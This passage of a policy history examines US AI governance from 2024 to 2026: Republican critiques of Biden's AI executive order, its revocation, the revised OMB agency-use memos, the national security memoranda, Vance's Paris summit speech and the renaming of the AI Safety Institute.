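His argument also depended on the danger being exaggerated. "These existential dangers are all theoretical," he said, adding that nobody had seen such damage from AI. He was right that nobody had seen a catastrophe, but a government tests a product before an accident to learn whether the danger is real, and an official who suspects companies of hype has good reason to want independent tests. Cruz accepted that AI created some risks "that we can guard against now—such as cybersecurity vulnerabilities," and the bill gave priority to testing for those risks.

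### Two kinds of censorship

The Republican-majority House Judiciary Committee published its staff report on December 18, 2024. The staff named two threats, "AI-powered censorship" and "censored AI." In the first, a government or platform uses AI to find and suppress what people write. In the second, a developer trains a model to refuse some questions or favor some answers.

Trump's promise in Iowa was about AI-powered censorship, which had little to do with the order he wanted to cancel. Such censorship is a serious danger, and people doing anti-authoritarian work worry about it too, but Biden had not told agencies to remove Americans' posts. The Examiner mentioned federal money for iVerify, a United Nations program that helps developing countries identify false claims. Republicans thought this violated the First Amendment, but revoking the order would not have ended the grant.

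The charge of AI censorship was more closely connected to what the administration was doing. In July 2023, companies had promised the White House that they would test their models for bias and discrimination. In July 2024, NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI, which produces text and images. Cruz quoted the Commerce Department's description of the guide in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in November. According to that description, the guide was meant to help developers deal with risks such as "mis- and disinformation or hate speech and other harmful content." A model adjusted to avoid misinformation will reflect somebody's opinion about what is false, and the government was giving developers advice about misinformation.

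Whether that advice was coercion is a separate question. In *NRA v. Vullo* (May 2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not threaten them to suppress speech. NIST's guide was voluntary, and the order's reporting duty did not let the government block a model. The July commitments support the Republican case somewhat better, because companies made them to a White House that was already talking about "government action," so they were not entirely voluntary. Even so, proof of coercion would need something more specific, such as an official threatening a company over its model's output. In March 2025 the Judiciary Committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, was still asking 16 technology companies for communications that might show this kind of pressure, which suggests the committee did not have them when its staff wrote the report.

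Republicans also had an argument about the future that did not depend on proving past coercion. Another Senate Commerce Committee report concerned the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress had created with broad bipartisan support to protect national security. The report accused the Biden administration of turning CISA into "an unaccountable censorship agency" and recommended that members of Congress consider this history before setting up new agencies for AI.

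The history is disputed. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, in June 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over federal contacts with social media platforms, including CISA's, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries. It did not decide whether officials had broken the law. Either way, an institute that can test a model for bioweapons knowledge has the staff and access to test it for political opinions, and a future administration might ask it to. That worry applies to every administration, including the one that took office in January 2025 and later set its own conditions on bias in the models it buys. A statute that confined the institute to security testing would give more protection than leaving its duties to whoever is president. The bill partly did this, and Cruz tried to remove the institute from it.

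### The Defense Production Act

Critics also objected to the legal basis of the order's reporting duty, because Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a law about military supply, to demand information about commercial software. Their broader complaint was about presidential power. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at a free-market think tank, said the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree," according to the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. Cruz's amendment would have barred oversight without an act of Congress.

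The administration could reasonably answer that the statute allows studies of what industry can supply. A single survey, like the one the Commerce Department sent in January 2024, looks much like such a study. The rule the department proposed in September is harder to defend. It would have required quarterly reports, indefinitely, from companies that might have no defense contracts, which begins to look like using the statute to regulate an industry. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

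Of the three objections, this one applied most directly to the order's provisions on catastrophic risks. The civil rights provisions mostly rested on other laws, so a senator who thought Biden had misused the Defense Production Act was objecting to the reports on biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. That senator could think the reports were a good idea but still believe Congress should have authorized them.

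The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that Congress had still passed no law giving the government broad authority over AI. This inaction weakens complaints about executive decrees from members of Congress but doesn't refute them, since a legislature's failure to act does not give its powers to the president. Cruz's position was more awkward because he also opposed the bill in front of him, which attempted to do by statute part of what Biden had done by order.

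### Whether testing was the target

Neither Trump's quoted Iowa remarks nor the platform's two sentences mentioned testing, and both of the House staff's threats were about speech. On this evidence alone, Republicans would seem to have disliked what Biden had packaged with the tests and had no particular opinion about the tests themselves. Statements from the bill's Republican sponsors support this reading. Young said its voluntary standards would encourage innovation "while accounting for potential risks," and Blackburn's office advertised the testing.

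Cruz is the main exception. At the markup he objected to "a radical AI Safety Institute," which he said White House political officials and members of big tech would run. In his opening statement he listed disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race" together as things the bureaucracy claimed to be saving people from, mocking the Biden administration's broad definition of safety. Harris had combined the harms so that each would be taken seriously, but Cruz did it so that a listener who thought one was silly would dismiss the rest. He did not mention biological weapons, which would have been the hardest example to ridicule.

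Cruz went further in his letter to Garland of November 21, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. He put "risks" and "safety" in quotation marks and wrote that the academics and technocrats who use these words mean disinformation, bias and damage to the environment. His sources for this definition included an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report discusses all three, but it also has sections on cyberattacks, the misuse of biology and loss of control over AI, which Cruz left out.

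The letter was about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group. GovAI and the British government's AI Safety Institute were holding a conference in San Francisco on how companies should handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Cruz thought GovAI should have registered with the Justice Department as a foreign agent. He wrote that it "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy," citing as evidence that it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He also complained that GovAI had helped shape NIST's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which he expected to become a regulatory framework. By this point, Cruz had extended his objection to the order's politics to people and documents concerned with catastrophic risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and was describing them as part of the left.

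Cruz could support a law against a harm from AI, and a law with "safety" in its title, but "AI safety" had come to mean something else to him. At the July markup he promoted his own Take It Down Act, which he had written with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would make it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and require platforms to remove them. In London, Harris had used nearly the same harm as an example of what AI safety should cover. Cruz called his bill "a tailored solution to a real problem," and in the same statement he praised Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act.

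Other politicians proposed keeping the testing under a different name. A House bill in late 2024, parallel to one in the Senate, would have authorized a similar body called the "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" (Future of Life Institute, 2024). House Republicans also helped produce two quite different approaches to AI within two days. The House's bipartisan task force published its recommendations on December 17, and the Judiciary Committee's staff report followed the next day. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses to the recommendations.

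Trump's advisers did not all take Cruz's view either. Elon Musk opposed "woke" AI but had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, so he accepted only half of Biden's definition of safety. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group co-founded by a former Democratic congressman, was collecting signatures to have Trump appoint Musk as his special adviser on AI. The newspaper nevertheless summed up the coming policy change as a choice of "freedom for the booming technology rather than safety."

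## The revocation of January 2025 and what replaced the order

On January 20, 2025, the day he took office, Trump kept his campaign promise to revoke Executive Order 14110. It was the 59th of 78 items revoked in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also canceled Biden's directives on climate, voting access and drug prices. In the opening section, Trump justified the revocations by attacking diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism." He did not mention AI there, so the section does not show whether he objected to the bioweapons tests, the bias audits or both.

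Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated aim is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The order does not contain the word "safety," and "safe" appears only where it cites the title of Biden's order.

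Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with the dominance policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The phrase about ideological bias appears undefined in the new order's purpose section and was not part of this test. It had little practical force until the "woke AI" order of July 2025.

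The review mattered because revoking an order doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. OMB's memo on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10, stayed in force for another ten weeks, even though it took its definitions of "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination" from an order on racial equity that Trump had revoked in the same list as the AI order.

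### What happened to each part

| Biden-era provision | What happened to it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on the largest models | Ended with the order | Commerce never finalized its proposed rule |
| OMB rules for agencies' risky uses of AI | Returned in April 2025 as M-25-21, with fewer safeguards | In force; agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply |
| OMB rules for buying AI | Returned in April 2025 as M-25-22 | Later purchasing rules add conditions on bias |
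| Guidance on civil rights law | Lost the order behind it | The discrimination laws it explained still apply |
| National security memorandum and its prohibited uses | Survived until June 5, 2026 | Trump's replacement has general principles but no comparable list |

The reporting duty disappeared most completely, probably because of its legal form rather than its subject. There was no final rule, so nothing beyond the order itself had to be repealed.

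Later cooperation with companies was voluntary. In June 2026 Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" AI companies, which could include joint red-teaming. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw that directive and a separate executive order on AI security as signs of a more cautious administration. But a company with an alarming test result can decline a partnership, which it could not do with a mandatory survey.

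The civil rights work was harder to undo, and revoking the order did not repeal HHS's formal rule on discrimination in health care. But Trump also put pressure on this work on January 20, when he told every agency to take immediate steps to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology." He did not define the phrase, so an official unsure whether it covered bias audits had a good reason to stop doing them.

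### The two memos on how agencies use AI

Under Biden, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had sorted risky systems into two categories. "Rights-impacting" AI was the principal basis for a decision that seriously affected someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to these systems by December 1, 2024, or stop using them.

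OMB replaced that memo on April 3, 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) reproduces the new text, which uses a single category, "high-impact" AI, for systems with a significant effect on "rights or safety." The words "rights" and "safety" therefore moved from the label into the definition. OMB also told agencies to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient," which is close to the title of the order Trump had revoked. The Biden White House had already used the label "high-impact" for national security systems in October 2024.

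The safeguards changed more than the label did. In the 2024 memo, the last five in this table applied only to rights-impacting AI.

| Safeguard | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Written impact assessment | Yes | Yes, plus costs and a signature accepting the risk |
| Review by someone who did not develop the system | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | Periodic human review, "where feasible" |
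| Training for operators | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to people who deal with the system | Yes | No |
| Tests for unequal performance across demographic groups | Yes | No, but the assessment covers plans against unlawful discrimination |
| Public consultation | Agencies had to consult affected communities | Agencies must let people submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to a person after an adverse decision | Yes | No |
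| Human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Option to choose a human instead | Yes, where practicable | No |

OMB kept nearly all the safeguards that make a system reliable but removed or weakened most of those that dealt with equity or gave the affected person some control. This matches the Republican objections of 2024 fairly well, since Cruz's successful amendment had also targeted equity assessments and left security testing alone. The only safeguard for individuals that survived was the appeal, which now formally extends to systems that affect only safety. It is less useful without notice, though, because a woman who loses a benefit can appeal the decision but may not know that software made a mistake about her.

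OMB's 2025 memo kept the 2024 memo's waiver clause almost word for word, although Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists waivers among the key differences. Under both memos, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The 2025 memo loosened the rules more by adding an exemption for pilot programs. These must be small and temporary, and agencies should let people opt out when possible.

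### Which systems count as risky

Both memos list uses that agencies must presume to be risky. In the second memo, OMB kept policing, immigration decisions, medical care, public benefits, federal hiring and the suppression of protected speech. It also kept facial recognition in public places and the monitoring of social media by law enforcement, both important to people who worry about AI-assisted repression. It removed election systems, industrial pollution, emotion detection, the monitoring of students, child custody and the copying of someone's voice or likeness without consent. Agencies must still apply the safeguards to an unlisted use that fits the general definition, but they don't have to presume that it does.

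The narrower wording may matter more than the shorter list. In 2024 the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, but in 2025 it covered only AI that serves as "a principal basis" for a decision. Software that scores job applicants and recommends some clearly influences who gets hired, but whether it is a principal basis for the decision depends on how much of their own judgment the hiring manager adds.

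The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, used that opening in August 2026 to tell agencies that AI for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a tool can still strongly affect the outcome. OPM's test depends on independent review, and an official with 300 applications and a ranked list may not read far past the top candidates. The 2024 definition also used the words "principal basis," so a Biden-era agency could have reached the same conclusion, but its chief AI officer would have had to document a risk assessment and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Since 2025,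 another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees it on request.

Agencies' compliance has been uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done around the April 3, 2026, deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems and withdrawn four others from use. The Energy Department reclassified two systems, one of them Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so that the safeguards no longer applied. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not published updates. DHS was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and match their faces against government records. DHS later updated its inventory and moved several uses out of the high-impact category. FedScoop found that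 Customs and Border Protection had given no justification for moving one of them.

### The rules for buying AI

OMB also changed its advice on contracts. The 2024 memo on agency use encouraged agencies buying generative AI to ask for the results of red-teaming against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs." It also recommended checking whether companies collected face and fingerprint data lawfully, and considering the carbon emissions of data centers. None of this is in the 2025 version, although OMB still recommends testing products in real conditions and preventing government data from being used to train commercial AI.

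The sentence on red-teaming shows a practical drawback of defining safety broadly. Biden's officials had listed unsafe and discriminatory outputs together, and OMB dropped the whole list, although it could have removed only bias testing by deleting one word.

The separate purchasing memo of April 2025, M-25-22, favors American products. It also requires agencies to involve their privacy and civil liberties staff when planning a purchase, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*, so this part of the old approach was also kept. OMB added conditions on ideological bias in December 2025. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, wrote its own AI contract terms, which took effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

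### Whether the old rules were holding agencies back

The administration justified the new memos mainly as a way to speed up AI adoption. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a White House statement (2025). Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, gave this claim some support in 2026 when he said that "overly cautious" agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. An agency that fears paperwork may avoid a useful tool, which slows service to the public without making anyone safer.

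The 2024 safeguards probably caused little delay, since they had been binding for only four months when OMB replaced them. Agencies reported 1,757 uses of AI in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The new policy may have contributed to this increase, but so would better and cheaper models. The increase also came before the new deadline for safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how much safeguards slow agencies down.

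Anex-Ries answered the complaint about bureaucracy by pointing out that an agency can still use a tool labeled high-impact if it tests the tool and watches for harm, which OPM's own memo also acknowledged. He thought OMB had kept a significant number of Biden's safeguards, and took this as a sign that support for them was not political. This is persuasive for testing, monitoring and human oversight, which two administrations hostile to each other both required, but not for demographic testing, where the policy changed in substance and the change followed the party dispute.

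The rules continued partly because Republicans could claim some of them as their own. OMB based the 2025 memo partly on Trump's first-term order on trustworthy AI and partly on laws that require agencies to plan and report their use of AI, so Trump could keep the safeguards without defending anything that had begun with Biden.

### National security and the nine prohibited uses

Executive Order 14110 had left national security systems to a separate memorandum. Biden signed it on October 24, 2024, as NSM-25, or *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The accompanying rules, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited nine uses of AI:

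- tracking or profiling people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech or assembly
- unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully putting someone at a disadvantage because of race, sex, religion or similar characteristics
- detecting a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason
- inferring religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
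- estimating civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained supervision
- making the final decision on someone's immigration status
- circulating intelligence based only on AI without a clear warning
- removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Two of these bans cover only "unlawful" conduct, so they added little to existing law. Others were more specific. For example, an intelligence agency might find a legal argument for reading emotions from video, but the framework required a reason that was both lawful and justified.

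Trump's January 20 list of revocations did not include NSM-25. He instead ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due in 45 days. NSM-25 continued to govern national security AI until June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. It contained the strictest limits on surveillance and outlasted the main order by more than 16 months.

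On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He argued that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and made the military dependent on single suppliers. The new memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance." It requires systems to be reliable and controllable and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties. It does not mention emotion detection, biometric inference, immigration decisions or nuclear weapons.

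In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" because both presidents wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI. He was less sure that anyone would trust this White House to carry out such a policy. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the surveillance ban left open who decides what is lawful, and wanted Congress to write it into law. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

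Horowitz is right about the continuity in testing and the chain of command, but it is much weaker for the prohibited uses. The government's own lawyers decide, at least at first, what a ban on unlawful surveillance covers. The 2024 rule against tracking people solely for exercising their rights gave an analyst a specific reason to refuse an order to compile a list of protesters. Under NSPM-11, the analyst has a general principle and a superior who is accountable for applying it.

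Trump gave officials until September 3, 2026 to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, modeled where appropriate on OMB's 2025 memo. The administration does not appear to have published one by December. Copying the memo would bring back impact assessments and human oversight but not the bans, because the memo has no list of prohibited uses.

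## Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris summit

On February 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. It was his first major policy speech in office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. Vance made much the same case to heads of government that Cruz had made to a Senate committee, but his French hosts had already dropped the word "safety" from the event's name.

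### How the summit lost the word

Britain held the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in May 2024, dropped "safety" from the name, and added innovation and inclusion as main themes. France called the third the AI Action Summit. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes the summit's chief organizer, Anne Bouverot, as saying that safety tends to focus on risks and "prevent people from being on the front foot." The word "action" was meant to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet." Transformer's *Leaked* reports that Bouverot had also dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction."

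France's objections dated from Biden's presidency, and some were aimed at the United States. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) describes a French government commission that treated the dangers of frontier models largely as hype. It suggested that talk of danger helped justify barriers to newcomers, which would protect the leading companies, most of them American. Biden's order had told American cloud providers to report foreigners who trained powerful models on their computers, and the commission saw this as a way to slow foreign rivals and spy on them. Cruz had also accused the safety camp of protecting incumbents. But he thought regulation would drive innovation to China, while the French thought it would keep innovation in America.

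Before Vance left for Paris, the Trump administration canceled the trips of AI Safety Institute staff and other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). Two advisers from the White House science office went instead.

### Vance's four points

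The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) runs to about fifteen minutes. Vance numbered his main points:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard," and the United States would be the partner other countries chose.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship."
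4. AI would create jobs and make workers more productive, and would never replace human beings.

None of the four points is about safety, but Vance used the word five times, in four passages.

### What he meant by safety

Near the beginning, Vance said that his subject was "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which had given the 2023 Bletchley summit its title. That summit had mostly concerned the most advanced models, so Vance was setting aside catastrophic risks. He did so only as a topic for the morning, though, and gave no reason to think the risks were small. He then complained that conferences on new technology were usually "too risk averse."

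The best-known line came in a passage about energy. After complaining that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids, Vance said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. "Safety" here stands for any caution that slows construction, which fits neither the narrow nor the broad meaning well. A listener could apply it to bioweapons tests, bias audits or environmental rules.

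In the third passage, Vance repeated the regulatory capture argument. He said that the people demanding the strictest rules were very often those who already led the market, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. This is mainly an attack on the narrow meaning of AI safety, because the federal measures that large AI companies had backed, such as the 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute, were about testing for weapons and cyberattacks. In the next sentence he turned to "ahistorical social agendas," citing image generators that showed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. Just before, he had warned of "massive players" who wanted to censor users or control their thoughts. A listener could easily conclude that the companies asking for safety rules were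 the same ones falsifying history.

Vance's question about incumbents is fair to ask of any company that wants regulation, but his claim that incumbents were asking for it is weaker. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, replied that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all opposed the relevant regulations, in private even more than in public. Outsiders can't check what the companies did in private, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sky News during the summit that Europeans "don't have to regulate more." Rob Reich, a senior fellow at Stanford, argued in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had nearly matched the leading models at a fraction of the cost, disproved the idea that safety advocacy merely protects big companies. But incumbents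 may have wanted to keep rivals out even though DeepSeek's success shows they had not managed to.

At the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He called such weapons dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and suggested that AI was similar. Safety concerns would not all "go out the window," he said, but "focus matters." He did not specify which concerns would remain. A sword is dangerous only because of the person holding it, so the comparison suggests that they would include misuse by terrorists or hostile states, but not an AI system escaping its owners' control.

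Vance was most precise about safety when he criticized the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online content. He said the internet should of course be "a safe place," but that stopping a predator from reaching a child was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion "that the government thinks is misinformation." He thus accepted child protection as part of safety but rejected control of misinformation. Cruz had made a similar distinction when he promoted his bill on intimate deepfakes.

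Vance did not mention biological weapons or any danger from AI systems acting on their own. He came closest to the dangers in section 4 of Biden's order when he promised to keep adversaries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people." In doing so, he conceded that some capabilities are dangerous, at least when foreign adversaries have them.

### What he said about authoritarian uses of AI

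Vance spent about a minute and a half on authoritarian states. He said "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI software to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. He also said some regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He promised that the administration would block these efforts, "full stop," by protecting American AI and chips from theft and working with allies to extend the protections. He warned other governments that buying cheap, subsidized technology, from security cameras to 5G equipment, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that wanted to seize their information systems.

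Vance did not name a country, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, wrote that he appeared to mean China. His references to subsidized cameras and 5G equipment make that hard to doubt.

People who do anti-authoritarian work on AI would have welcomed much of this, because it treats surveillance, censorship and propaganda as serious enough to justify government action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity," but the company's list of priorities began with the need for democracies to stay ahead in AI and to stop authoritarian countries from using it to dominate militarily.

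Vance found censorship among foreign adversaries, in European law and at large technology companies, but he found surveillance only abroad. He did not mention that an American agency could use the same surveillance software on Americans, nor did he cite Biden's ban on tracking people solely for exercising their rights, which was still in force that day. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* defended this emphasis, arguing that if regulation cripples Western companies, autocracies will fill the gap, and free speech, privacy and civil rights will suffer around the world. This is a good reason to care which country leads, but it assumes that American systems protect those rights. A face-recognition tool made in California protects privacy only if a law or a contract limits what its buyer can do with it.

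Vance said the administration would "ensure" that AI systems developed in America were free from ideological bias. To do that, officials have to decide what counts as bias, much as European regulators have to decide what counts as misinformation.

### The declaration

The summit's closing statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists the European Union, the African Union Commission and 58 countries, including China and India, as signatories. The United States and Britain did not sign.

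The signatories called for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy." They also mentioned gender equality, linguistic diversity and AI's energy use. They praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety but added no commitment on testing frontier models. They did not mention weapons or loss of control.

The American government "declined to set out its reasons," according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that it objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The week before, Transformer had published a draft dated January 30 and predicted that this language would cause trouble.

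A British government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain had not signed the declaration because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, a minister repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Downing Street denied following Washington, with a spokesman saying, "This isn't about the US" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to work out what in the text Britain disagreed with. Britain signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it is unlikely to have shared the reported American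 dislike of environmental language.

The American refusal to sign is poor evidence of hostility to work on catastrophic risks, because the declaration barely covered them. Some of the people most worried about those risks also opposed signing. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes." Mowshowitz blamed the American delegation for demanding that the text leave out the gravest risks. If the delegation did demand this, it acted quickly, because the January 30 draft, written ten days after Trump took office, is nearly identical to the final text.

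### Supporters, critics and people who disliked the word

Mowshowitz reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called the speech "brilliant." Michael Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, praised it under the heading "Beyond Safety Debates" as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. He wanted regulators to rely mainly on existing laws and criticized American states that were considering European-style rules.

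Reich called the demotion of safety a "dangerous myopia" because the heads of the leading AI companies were predicting radically more powerful systems soon. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." European leaders objected more mildly. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke after Vance had left and said that AI "has to be safe," but also promised to cut red tape.

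Other people who wanted AI regulated were glad to see the term "AI safety" go. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University defended government testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks and wanted more attention to bias, but he welcomed the term's decline in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025). He thought politicians had adopted it because it was vague enough to cover real security risks while also placating people who feared extinction. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcomed the declaration's move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats.

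MacCarthy thought the phrase "AI safety" had always suggested human extinction. Three months earlier, Cruz had told the attorney general that it meant disinformation, bias and environmental damage. They disliked the term for different reasons, and only Cruz was a Republican politician. The term was easy to drop because so few people defended it.

### Whether the speech changed how people talked

A speech like this can work as an elite cue because it is short and easy to quote, and because few voters had a settled opinion about AI safety. A Republican who had never heard of AI safety could learn from Vance that his side preferred "opportunity." But Vance contrasted America with Europe and did not mention Biden or the Democrats, so listeners had to infer the domestic contrast. Supporters made that contrast explicit, as when R Street compared the speech with Biden's "fundamentally fear-based"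 policy.

The most striking evidence of a change came from Britain, where the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, three days after the speech. Fortune (2025) described his tone as "very similar" to Vance's, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech." Kyle told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). Richards cited the new name as a sign that other nations were taking the same approach.

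The timing suggests a link to Vance's speech, but three days is very little time to rename a government body. The UK government also announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic that day, which must have taken longer to prepare. British officials may have anticipated what Washington wanted, though Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* questions this "undeniably convenient narrative" and looks for domestic causes. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change," according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and its chair said it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, the institute kept its work on catastrophic risks and lost only the word "safety" in its name and a commitment on bias that had always been minor.

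The evidence about companies is thinner. According to CSIS, many had written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented them in Paris. They talked about innovation and new products instead. Much of this happened before Vance spoke, so the companies were probably following the French agenda. Anthropic's statement on the summit uses "security" five times and "safety" once, but it still asks governments to measure the risks of weapons and autonomous AI. The word choice could be an adjustment to the new administration, or "security" could just be the natural word for those risks. *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quoted Vance, welcomed his focus on opportunity and recommended replacing "AI safety" with "responsible AI."

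Others had already begun to drop the word "safety," and Vance probably sped up the change. CSIS noted widespread rumors at the summit that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, whose staff did not attend, would soon also lose the word from its name.

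## The AI Safety Institute and its two new names

As rumored at the Paris summit, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was renamed. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Its staff have tested new models for dangerous capabilities under all three names. They have lost much of their freedom to tell the public what they find, but not until a year after "safety" was dropped from the name.

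### How the institute began

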